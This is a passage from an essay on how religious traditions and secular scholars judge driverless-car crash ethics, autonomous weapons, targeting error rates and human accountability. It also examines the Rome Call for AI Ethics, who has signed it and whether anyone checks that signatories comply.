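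The argument has two limits. Real people do not share the risks equally, and someone who walks everywhere may object to a rule that sends cars onto the pavement. Counting deaths also gives no reason to choose between the pavement and the wall, since one person dies either way.

Based on Rabbi Akiva's ruling, Bleich forbids engineers to program a car to drive off a cliff to avoid a full bus, and says nobody may kill himself to save others. Rabbi Abraham Isaac Kook and Yisraeli thought a person may choose to give up his life for someone else. On their view, a car might offer its passenger a setting that would sacrifice him to save others, but he could not make that choice for a child in the next seat.

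Taubes gives arguments for two ways of programming the car. One would minimise deaths, because every option counts as an act. The other would protect the passengers, even if several other people would die, because the engineer is trying to save people and nobody is yet in danger when the program is written. He leaves the decision to the leading authorities.

Some critics think trolley problems are misleading. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* objects that a real car makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty and seldom faces one stark choice. That is fair, but those decisions raise the same moral question in a milder form. A car overtaking a cyclist can leave more room for the cyclist or for the lorry in the next lane. Over millions of journeys, how much room cars leave on each side will determine who bears more of the risk. A company that puts its passengers first will tend to design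 its cars to keep away from the lorry, which puts the cyclist at greater risk.

### Direct causes, indirect causes and the sinking ship

In Islamic law, liability for a death on the road depends partly on how directly someone caused it. The Mecelle, the nineteenth-century Ottoman civil code, summarises the rules that Hanafi jurists applied to damage. Someone who does harm directly must pay for it even if he did not intend it, while someone who causes harm indirectly pays only if he was at fault. If a man digs a pit in a public road and another man throws an animal into it, the second man pays.

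A human driver who swerves into a bystander is a direct cause, so he owes compensation even if he saved five people. In a driverless car, the machine has no legal capacity, and the passenger and the engineer seem to be indirect causes at most. The bystander's family would then have to prove that the passenger or the engineer was at fault, which they would not have to do against a driver.

Omoola (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Tortious Liability*, draws on the rules about animals. Most jurists hold a rider liable for the harm his horse does, because he controls it, and they hold a third person liable if he provoked the animal. They generally excuse the owner of an animal that does harm by itself, unless he was negligent. A passenger who only enters a destination has much less control than a rider. Omoola says at one point that the owner of an empty car is liable for the harm it does,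 but later concludes that the owner may not be. A more practical suggestion is to compensate victims through *takaful*, a form of Islamic mutual insurance, so that the family receives something without having to find a culprit.

According to Nevins, two Israeli rabbis, Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, also reasoned from animals. They compared a driverless car to a donkey that walks by itself rather than an ox that a farmer controls at the plough, and concluded that users should not have to pay for freak accidents. In the later lecture reported by The Jewish Chronicle, Nevins pointed out that Jewish law treats an ox's owner more severely if the ox has gored before. By analogy, someone who keeps using a car with a known fault would have a weaker defence.

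These rules settle who pays, but not whom the car should hit. The closest Islamic precedent for that question is a case that scholars trace to the jurist al-Ghazali, who died in 1111. In the version told by Zain Ali, who teaches theology at the University of Auckland, the captain of a leaking ship with 300 passengers can reach shore only if ten go overboard. Al-Ghazali forbids throwing them off. In Ali's summary, doing so would use them purely as a means, might lead to more killings if the ship met further trouble, and would violate their right to life.

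In his work on legal theory, al-Ghazali allows an army to shoot at an enemy using human shields if the whole community would otherwise certainly perish. He does not allow one person to be thrown off a sinking ship to save the others, because they are only a limited number. Five people on a crossing are also a limited number, so by the same reasoning, saving them would not justify killing a bystander. The bystander also has a stronger complaint than anyone on the ship, because he was safe on the pavement, while the man thrown overboard would otherwise have drowned with the rest.

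Not all Muslim scholars would reason this way. Elmahjub and Qadir (2023), in *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms*, assessed crash programs by *maslaha*, the public benefit that Islamic law aims to secure. They found two approaches in the classical jurists, one resembling an ethics of fixed duties and the other an ethics of results. Al-Ghazali's ruling on the ship fits the first. A jurist who cared more about results could cite a maxim in the Mecelle legal code that people should bear a private harm to prevent a public one. But the code's example is banning an ignorant doctor from practice, a much smaller private harm than a pedestrian's death.

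### What does the engineer intend?

Catholic moral theology can address such cases with the doctrine of double effect, which scholars usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. The doctrine can permit an act that causes a death if the person acting foresees the death but does not intend it, either as a goal or as a means, and has a serious enough reason to act. An engineer who programs the car to swerve wants it to miss the five, and the plan would work just as well if the pavement were empty. So a Catholic could defend the swerve, though not a program that steered into a heavy pedestrian to slow the car down.

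The Theravāda rules on traps lead to a similar result. Nevins mentions a Buddhist chapter in the 2012 collection *Robot Ethics*, but it is about robots in general. The nearest precedent is probably the case of a monk who digs a hole for an innocent purpose. The standard commentary judges him only by that purpose. By the same reasoning, an engineer who wants to save five people would not be a killer in the full sense. Unlike the monk's stationary hole, however, her program directs the car towards a particular person.

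Buddhists also admire people who give up their lives for others. In a well-known story, the Buddha in a past life feeds his own body to a starving tigress. The story could inspire a passenger to choose to hit the wall, but it does not entitle a manufacturer to make that choice for her, because the Buddha's sacrifice was admirable only as his own choice.

### Germany's rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its 14 members included Anton Losinger, the Catholic auxiliary bishop of Augsburg. The others were mainly lawyers, philosophers, engineers, and representatives of carmakers and consumers. Losinger's membership shows that he could work with the others on a common text, but it does not make the result Church teaching.

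The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that the rules begin with the aim of making roads safer for everyone. A car must put human life before animals and property. According to the text quoted by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The commission also prohibited engineers from programming cars to "offset victims against one another".

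The ban on personal features is simple to apply. If the bystander on the pavement is 85 and the passenger is 20, the car may not hit the bystander because of their ages. Rava would presumably agree, since he denied that anyone can tell whose blood is redder. The ban on offsetting victims is harder to apply, because the commission added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". This resembles the argument about the statistical man. Engineers may lower everyone's risk in advance, but the car may not sacrifice a particular person to save others.

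German constitutional law helps explain the caution. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not use innocent passengers as a means of saving people on the ground. Bleich reached the same conclusion about the plane that hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. Jachter disagreed, arguing that a government at war may take actions that are forbidden to a private person.

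The commission also held that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not. In the example, this protects the person on the pavement. It is also hard to reconcile with Nevins's priority for the occupants, who chose to travel by car. The commission thought that no program for choosing between one life and another could be beyond ethical dispute, because so much depends on the actual situation. Leo XIV later made a similar claim, that moral judgement cannot be reduced to calculation. But a manufacturer that writes no rule for the crash still determines what the car does when its brakes fail.

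Germany turned part of the code into law in 2021, when it allowed cars without a driver to operate in approved areas. Their accident-avoidance systems must give human life the highest priority. If a car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. A human supervisor must be able to switch the car off remotely, but could not react quickly enough to help in the last second before a crash.

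The law has no explicit rule about numbers, so it does not settle whether the car should hit one person or five. Mois Navon, the rabbi and Mobileye engineer, would want the government to decide that as well. In a talk described in YU News' *Mois Navon, Self-Driving Cars and the Trolley Problem* (2020), he favoured programming cars to save the many, but said Mobileye would not make such moral decisions and would program what its customers wanted. He considered programmers, suppliers, carmakers, owners and governments as possible decision-makers, and thought only a government could be impartial. A carmaker has an interest in favouring the passenger, who is its customer, over the people on the crossing.

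## Would a safer machine answer the religious objections?

Some religious critics say that machines err too often, and a machine that killed fewer people by mistake would answer that objection. It would not address the objections that nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does, or that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to decide about a human life. Most of the religious bodies and scholars combine these objections, so better performance would weaken their case but not refute it.

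| Tradition | Machines err too often | Nobody can answer for the death | A machine is the wrong kind of thing to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Leo XIV makes the protection of civilians a criterion | He wants an identifiable chain of responsibility | His main argument: moral judgement needs a conscience |
| Protestant | Pillay, of the World Council of Churches, expects more civilian deaths | Pillay fears a gap; the 2019 evangelical signatories say that people always stay responsible | Pillay and Walker appeal to human dignity |
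| Islamic | Muhammad and Rahmani doubt that machines can tell who is a lawful target | Their argument from ahliyyah (legal capacity) | They add that a machine cannot worship |
| Jewish | Seldom central; Abraham expects machines to err less | Lichtenstein feared harm too indirect to punish | Nevins, Berman and Brody want a person to judge |
| Buddhist | Seldom central | Karma stays with people; Soka Gakkai's Ikeda asked who would feel remorse | Soka Gakkai objects to treating people as data |

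Pillay's forecast and the Islamic doubts about targeting would have to change if the evidence did, but the Catholic position would hardly change. Leo rejects the idea that machines might tell right from wrong "with greater consistency than a human being" because he thinks consistency is not what makes a judgement moral.

### Forty fewer deaths and fifteen new victims

In a hypothetical country, human drivers kill 100 people a year. Driverless cars replace them and kill 60, of whom 45 would have died anyway and 15 would have lived under human driving. The cars have therefore saved 55 people and killed 15 others, for a net of 40 fewer deaths.

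Anyone who objects only to errors should welcome the cars, and a Jew who takes the duty to save life seriously might think the country is obliged to adopt them. The 15 may still die in ways that seem especially senseless. According to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman in 2023, and a driverless Cruise car then dragged her 20 feet. Most people would not have kept driving if they knew someone was under the car.

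The objection about responsibility gives a less comfortable result. Suppose a drunk or careless driver was to blame for 70 of the original 100 deaths, and nobody was to blame for the other 30. If nobody is to blame for any of the 60 deaths with machines driving, fewer people die but the number of deaths without a culprit doubles. A person who cared only about blame would have to prefer the human drivers. Hardly anyone would accept 40 more deaths in order to have someone to blame, and the families of the 15 could still get compensation.

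The objection that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to make life-and-death decisions applies to self-driving cars only when engineers program them to choose between victims. A car that hits a pedestrian because it misread a shadow has not judged that the pedestrian should die, and neither has its manufacturer.

Some rabbis would still compare the 15 to the bystander whom the deflected arrow kills. The argument about the "statistical man" is a good reply unless the new risk falls on one group. If all 15 were cyclists, and only five of the original 100 were, at least three times as many cyclists would die as before.

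Now suppose the 100 are civilians whom soldiers kill by mistake, and autonomous weapons would mistakenly kill 60. Someone who objects to machines because they make errors would again have reason to prefer them. But the weapons also kill enemy fighters deliberately, and Leo and the leaders of Soka Gakkai object to those deaths too.

The arithmetic also assumes that the amount of fighting stays the same. Leo expects AI to lower the threshold for violence and accustom people to the idea that violence "needs only to be optimized". If each battle killed 40% fewer civilians, two-thirds more battles would cancel the gain. Driverless taxis raise the same problem in a milder form. Streetsblog cites a report that those run by Waymo, the largest American operator, spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do.

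### What the crash data show

Driverless cars seem to crash much less than people. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tested this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Because companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that injured someone were 81% less frequent.

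None of those crashes killed anyone, but we can infer almost nothing about deaths from this, since human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance. Waymo's own peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covered more miles, 56.7 million in total. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By September 2026, Waymo (2026) had data from 270 million miles. Even over that distance, human drivers would have only about six fatal crashes at the rate in the IIHS study, so the evidence on serious injuries is much firmer than the evidence on deaths.

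The IIHS figures give some support to the worry about cyclists, since Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly above the human rate. But Waymo's rate is based on three crashes. In its larger dataset, Waymo found 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

Several things make the cars look like a bigger improvement than they would be for a careful driver. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there was nobody inside to injure. The cars kept off motorways during the study, and they travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human average also includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. As Teoh and colleagues point out, it measures how people actually drive, not how well they could. A sober, attentive driver who switches to a driverless taxi gains less than 68%, and perhaps nothing.

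The head of GHSA, the association of state road safety officials, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Streetsblog objects that human driving is too low a standard, since drivers die at ten times the rate of people on public transport. If the religious duty to save life means choosing the safest practical option, a city might satisfy it better with buses than with driverless cars.

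### Heller's case for autonomous weapons

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, makes the strongest secular case for letting machines fight. Heller (2023) argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does exactly what he intends. Real soldiers are frightened and short of sleep, and they often see what they expect to see. Heller thinks machines will eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers ever will.

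In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers his critics and restates his test. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of fighting only if it proves that the weapon obeys the law there at least as well as soldiers would. He expects machines to pass fairly soon in the air and at sea, but thinks they may need decades to pass in close fighting in cities, or may never pass. He says he will happily join the campaign against them if they do not improve enough.

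Heller gives two reasons for his optimism. First, a machine can be trained without rest, and nobody has to recreate the fear of death for it, whereas no exercise can safely teach a soldier how he will behave when he thinks he is about to die. Second, the law of war mostly depends on what an attacker can see. A soldier surrenders by raising his hands or waving a white flag, whatever he privately wants, so Heller thinks a machine could learn to recognise surrender. He admits that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

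Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that effectiveness is the wrong standard. Heller had pointed out that soldiers sometimes fire into an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill a person, and that a machine cannot. Heyns (2017), a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, saw "death by algorithm" as a challenge to assumptions underlying the world's ethical, legal and religious systems. These arguments resemble Leo's but do not depend on belief in God.

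Heller complains that his critics never explain why killers who understand death should kill fewer people. But their objection, like Leo's, does not depend on the number of deaths. He also says that his position is falsifiable and theirs is not. His forecast about machines is falsifiable, but his belief that casualties settle the question is a moral premise, and battlefield results could no more refute it than they could refute Leo's.

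Heller is right that a ban on autonomous weapons would mean the deaths of any civilians the weapons would have spared. If they would spare 40 civilians, whoever forbids them owes those civilians a reason. Rabbi Navon, who ranks life above dignity, would presumably not accept those deaths. Leo can answer part of this objection by arguing that the weapons make war easier to start and so won't reduce civilian deaths overall, but that part of his case then depends on a prediction, as Heller's does.

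The standard in Heller's test also comes from the law of war, which is looser than the minimum-force rule that Nevins applies to weapons. Machines might also do well under the stricter rule. Heller says in a footnote that it is better to disable a fighter than to kill him, and that hitting an arm or a leg takes accuracy.

### How often does AI pick the wrong target?

The law of war scholar Marta Bo doubts that anyone can yet make Heller's comparison. Armies publish too little about how often soldiers attack the wrong people, and states have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful. A machine's accuracy score comes from a sample of data, so it may not hold in the next war. Human and machine errors also overlap. If analysts assume that militants often change their phones, a program that applies this assumption to a whole population will repeat the analysts' mistake on a large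 scale.

Heller responds that psychologists have measured many of the relevant human weaknesses and armies know how accurately soldiers shoot. Both points are fair, but accurate shooting does not protect a civilian whom the shooter has mistaken for a fighter.

The few public accuracy figures come from journalists. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Project Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. The same year, Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that a check of several hundred people marked by the Lavender program had found it about 90% accurate. The program had marked as many as 37,000 people, so if the sample was typical, it wrongly marked about 3,700 of them as militants.

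Both figures are old for AI, and today's systems may be much better. Neither measures how many civilians died who would have lived if people had done the work alone. Researchers can calculate a taxi's crashes per mile because a company publishes the miles and a regulator collects the crash reports. No army seems to publish either kind of data for targeting. Heller puts the burden of proof on the state, so by his own test no state has publicly met it.

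### Is there always someone to blame?

Under both the Jewish rule on courtyards and the Buddhist ruling on pit traps, the person who started the process that caused the harm is to blame. These rules leave a responsibility gap only when a well-tested machine does something that a careful person had no reason to expect.

Such cases already occur without machines. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank has not committed a war crime, and Heller infers that the gap matters only if autonomous weapons enlarge it. Bo agrees that the gap exists but not that states must accept it. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe air strikes that go wrong because the analyst feels pressed to give a low estimate of casualties and the commander trusts it. Each can then believe that someone else is at fault. When AI is involved, programmers and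 data labellers can believe this too.

Esther Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, starts from Genesis 9, where God demands a reckoning for human blood. The Hebrew verb means to enquire or seek with care. On this reading, the first duty after a killing is to investigate it, which people can do even if they find no culprit. If the investigation fails, Reed wants governments to impute accountability, which means holding a person or institution answerable for acts they may not have committed themselves. She cites the prophet Amos, who threatens the ruler's officials with divine judgement as well as the ruler.

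Imputation would give a bereaved family someone to confront, but that may be the wrong person. Bo notes that after some air accidents, investigators blamed the pilots although automated systems had taken over much of the flying. Similarly, after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Leo's version of the chain is fairer because it includes those who "design, train, authorize and employ" the technology.

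A safer machine kills fewer people by mistake, but its remaining mistakes are the ones that testing did not reveal, so it is less likely that anyone deserves blame for them. For cars, that trade seems acceptable. But in war, the commander has chosen to send out something that kills, and "nobody could have known" is a weaker excuse from someone who did not need to launch it.

### When approval is only a click

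Many religious texts call for a human to approve each killing, but that approval can be cursory. Schwarz and Renic describe operators who sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" At that rate, each target gets 45 seconds, about twice as long as officers reported for Lavender.

More time would not fully solve the problem, because even experts defer to machines. In a 2023 experiment in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct answer 82% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. Supervising a machine also dulls attention. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that drivers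 supervising partly automated cars get tired from the monotony, and that many trust the system too much.

People can also trust a machine too little. Heller points to research on operators who ignore good advice, and concludes that humans belong in the loop when the weapon is unreliable and out of it when the weapon is reliable. That follows if approval is only meant to catch errors, but for Leo, approval must also be an act of judgement by someone who answers for it. An officer who clicks "accept" every 45 seconds catches few errors and exercises almost no judgement, so her main role is to be the person an inquiry can name.

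More accurate machines will make operators more likely to approve targets without checking them. An operator who has seen the system get 500 targets right has good reason to expect it to be right about the next one. An army could test whether its officers check targets by adding false ones to the queue and counting how many they reject.

Heller and his critics mostly compare soldiers with machines, but an army could also require both to agree before anyone fires. Suppose an officer and a machine would each wrongly approve attacks on 10 of every 100 civilians they assessed. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve an attack on only one civilian in 100. If the officer copied the machine, both would approve attacks on all 10. She would therefore have to record her own judgement before seeing the machine's, which takes time that a ship under missile attack does not have.

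This arrangement keeps much of the safety that Heller wants and leaves the decision to kill with a person. It also needs a weapon that can refuse an order to fire. The Holy See told a UN conference in 2021 that such systems should never have the capacity "to contradict what the human authority has prescribed" (quoted in Reed). Taken literally, that would forbid a weapon to refuse. But the diplomats were probably thinking of weapons that do more than their commanders ordered, and Leo has since written in favour of "allowing AI models to establish appropriate boundaries".

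## What does the Rome Call require of its signatories?

Leaders of many religions and several large technology companies have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short statement that the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020. Signing it commits them to six general principles. None of these is about killing, and nobody seems to be responsible for checking whether signatories follow them.

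### The 2020 text

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) covers ethics, education and rights in a few pages. It quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on human equality, and adds that nobody may use AI to exploit people and that people must know when they are dealing with a machine. It ends with six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

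Suppose a company that has signed the Rome Call is building a program to rank patients for ventilators. Transparency requires the program to be explainable "in principle". The Rome Call goes further elsewhere and says such systems should give individuals information on the logic behind a decision, so a patient should be able to get an explanation. Inclusion requires the company to consider everybody's needs, including those of people on long-term dialysis, whose kidney results might mislead the program. Responsibility requires those who design and deploy the program to act responsibly and openly, and impartiality forbids them to build in bias or act on it. The program must also work reliably, run securely and respect its users' privacy.

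A conscientious supplier would try to follow the Rome Call's principles anyway. The principles set no acceptable error rate and give the supplier no guidance when two of them conflict, for example when the more accurate model is harder to explain. They also leave open whether the program may choose the patient or only advise a doctor.

The Rome Call does not mention weapons, medicine or vehicles. The only high-risk technology it names is facial recognition, for which it encourages regulation, not a ban. Its closest reference to war is a hope that AI could help "build and maintain international peace".

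An arms company could plausibly claim to meet most of the principles. Its drone might record why it chose each target, ignore ethnicity, hit its targets reliably and resist hacking, and a named officer might launch it. Inclusion is harder to claim, since using the drone disregards the needs of the people it kills. An opponent could also cite the Rome Call's demand that AI systems "serve and protect human beings", but the company would answer that its drone protects the people behind the front line.

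The RenAIssance Foundation, the Vatican foundation that promotes the Rome Call, gives a shorter version of the principles on its web page *The call*. This version is stricter than the 2020 text in requiring that AI be "understandable to all" and that a person always answer for a machine's actions. The second requirement amounts to a rule against responsibility gaps, and the 2020 text has no such rule. The shorter version has spread widely, and Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026), for example, uses its sentence on responsibility.

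The two versions also describe the commitment differently. In 2020 the sponsors expressed "their desire to work together" to promote the principles, while on the foundation's page signatories "commit to follow and comply with" them. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) prints the full text and then the short principles, without explaining which takes precedence.

### Who has signed

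Five people signed the Rome Call on 28 February 2020: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the academy's president; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly of IBM; Qu Dongyu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Paola Pisano, Italy's innovation minister. Facebook, Google and Amazon were absent (Fortune, 2020).

Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. The Jewish signatory was Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. Exaudi's *AI Ethics*, released before the event, named the Muslim signatory as Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who leads the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Emirates' fatwa council. The photograph in FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) instead shows the forum's secretary general, Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, who may have signed for him.

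Cisco, which makes networking equipment, joined on 24 April 2024. Six days later Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Church of England, according to Light of Truth.

The largest group of religious leaders signed in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024, at the end of a two-day meeting with more than 150 participants from 13 countries. The Holy See Press Office's release, *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), lists 16 new signatories and 11 world religions. It includes Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and Bahá'í among the Eastern faiths. The Japanese organisers' version adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism but omits Zoroastrianism.

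Both releases greatly overstate how representative the Rome Call is. They note that 85% of the world's people identify with a religion and conclude that the Call is "representative of most people on the planet". Leaders such as the president of the World Fellowship of Buddhists took part in Hiroshima, but nobody consulted the billions of ordinary believers.

Two more American companies have joined since, the chipmaker Qualcomm in June 2025 and the software company Salesforce on 27 October 2025. Salesforce is the latest company whose signing the foundation has announced. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as technology leaders that had signed earlier. It does not list Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

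Religious and civic groups have kept joining. In January 2026 the foundation added the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya (I.M.A.M.), a Shia organisation in the United States. According to the RenAIssance Foundation, the academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace signed an agreement on 16 November 2026 to cooperate on the ethics of AI.

### Four texts that people confuse

The Hiroshima meeting produced three further texts, and only one of them asks for a ban on autonomous weapons.

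| Text | Date | Who stands behind it | On weapons and war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Call | February 2020 | All its signatories | Nothing on weapons; a hope that AI will serve peace |
| Hiroshima Addendum | July 2024 | Paolo Benanti presented it | Nothing |
| Hiroshima Appeal | July 2024 | The meeting's four organisers | Urges an immediate end to all armed conflicts |
| Pope Francis's message | July 2024 | Francis | Asks for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons |

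Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* applies the Rome Call's six principles to generative AI. Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Francis on AI, presented it on the first day. The addendum calls for people to be able to recognise machine-made content at once and, under "accountability", for ways to trace where a picture or video came from. Such tracing would help expose a forged video, but it has little to do with who is responsible for a death.

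The organisers presented the appeal on the second day. They were the Pontifical Academy for Life, Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interreligious relations. According to the Holy See Press Office, they repeated that people must use AI only for the good of humanity and the planet, and urged the international community to settle conflicts peacefully.

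Francis did not attend, and Paglia read his message aloud. In *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines* (Francis, 2024), the pope repeated the request for a ban from his G7 address a month earlier, and said it was crucial for those present to remind the world of it, "united as brothers and sisters". But the leaders signed the Rome Call, which does not request a ban. Some of them may well want one, but their signatures are not evidence of that, so it would be wrong to report that 11 religions called for a ban in Hiroshima.

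At the 2023 signing, Francis told the participants it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about someone's "life and future" to an algorithm (Francis, 2023). The Rome Call does not forbid that, provided the algorithm is explainable, unbiased and reliable.

### Who checks that signatories comply?

The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* lists the conditions for joining the Rome Call. An organisation should have no policies or past actions that are incompatible with the Call's principles. Once it has joined, it must make concrete commitments to apply them and report its initiatives. It must also help publicise the Call by promoting the principles to possible new signatories and giving the Call visibility.

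The foundation does not say who judges whether an applicant's record is compatible, or what a report must contain. It names no auditor, no penalty and no procedure for expelling a member. If a company broke its commitments, the academy could presumably take its name off the website, but the rules do not require it to.

The Next Web's *Vatican’s AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020), published days after the launch, objected that the Call supported new regulation without proposing any, and that its values were already common in corporate codes, including Microsoft's. In Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020), Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, warned of "ethics-washing", in which companies use vague guidelines in place of real action. She was speaking about such guidelines in general.

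IBM's own account partly supports the critics. When IBM renewed its commitment in Hiroshima, it pointed to its 2018 Principles for Trust and Transparency and to an ethics board that oversees its AI work. It did not credit the Rome Call with changing any product or practice. IBM probably found the text easy to sign because it already had a similar policy.

There seems to be no public record of a company altering a system or refusing a customer because of the Call. This is weak evidence that the Call has had no effect, since companies seldom explain such decisions and an engineer may have used its principles to win an internal argument. Outsiders could begin to judge its effect if signatories had to publish one decision a year that the Call had changed.

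The effects are easier to see among signatories that do not make AI. According to the Canadian Council of Churches' *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, a group within the council promised to teach its member churches about AI and encourage partners to sign. I.M.A.M. committed to dialogue, education and public awareness. The academy, IBM and the University of Notre Dame held a summit of universities on the Call. These activities spread the principles but cannot show whether developers follow them.

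### Companies that sell to armed forces

At the Hiroshima meeting, Smith said that people had created AI as a tool and must prevent it from becoming a weapon. His examples of misuse were deceiving voters, fraud and fake intimate images (Ichikawa 2024, *Religious Leaders, Academic Experts, and Tech Leaders Discuss AI Ethics for Peace*). He did not mention armies, which are among Microsoft's customers.

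Microsoft (2025) confirmed in May that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. It said it had reviewed concerns from employees and critics and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It also admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, so its review could not rule out such use.

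That August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft replied that its terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate, and on 25 September disabled some of the services it provided to the military. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) describes a letter, made public in October, in which rights groups urged the company to suspend all business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military.

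The Rome Call does not seem to have caused this documented change in a signatory's conduct. Semafor's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military unit from cloud services* links the decision to the newspaper's revelations, which had set off protests at Microsoft's offices. In its May statement, the company cited its terms of service, AI code of conduct and human rights commitments, but did not mention the Call.

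The Call would have been an awkward basis for a complaint anyway, because its privacy principle protects "users", and the user of the cloud service was the military unit, not the people whose calls it stored. Critics would have to rely on the Call's broader ban on exploiting people or its references to human rights.

Smith had defended military sales in 2018, before the Call existed. He argued that the people who defend the United States should have its best technology, and that a company that left the market would lose influence over how armies use that technology. A Catholic who accepts legitimate defence could agree with much of this, but the argument only justifies selling to armed forces in general. It does not justify selling software that chooses human targets.

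Selling to an army does not by itself break any of the six principles, so the charge of hypocrisy is hard to prove from the text. A better complaint is that companies gain moral credit from the Vatican without having to answer its main question about military AI. The academy could reply that excluding every company with military customers would leave few large technology companies to influence. It could still ask signatories to disclose whether they sell software for selecting targets.

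### What the faiths left out in order to agree

The Rome Call does not mention God, and it takes its account of human dignity from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Andrea Ciucci, a priest and the foundation's secretary general, who helped coordinate the Hiroshima meeting, said in Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024) that if religions sat down to discuss theology, "we will never get out of it alive". Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, said the document did not take the viewpoint of one religion.

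Signatories of the Rome Call agree that people have equal dignity, that AI should not discriminate, and that those who make and use it should act responsibly. They need not agree on whether dignity comes from God or whether people have a soul. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about in a similar way. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who took part in UNESCO's discussions of human rights in the 1940s, recalled that people with opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

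The Rome Call also does not address whether a war can be just, when a person may kill, or whether a machine could ever make a moral judgement, though the reasons behind its principles would have to settle these questions. Rabbi Navon, who ranks life above dignity, and Leo XIV, who wants a human conscience behind every decision to kill, could both accept all six principles. They would still disagree about a police robot that shot a gunman to save hostages, even if it was explainable, unbiased and reliable.

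## Have religious bodies changed law and policy?

Religious bodies have helped keep autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda for 13 years, but no government seems to have changed its policy on them because of a religious argument. Timing rarely shows whether religious leaders influenced a decision, because they usually spoke at the same time as campaigners, scientists and the Red Cross, who wanted much the same thing. Better evidence would be a law that borrows a religious body's wording, or a government that changes its vote and gives a religious reason. There is a little evidence of this kind from the nuclear ban treaty, and even less from the talks on autonomous weapons.

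### Thirteen years in Geneva

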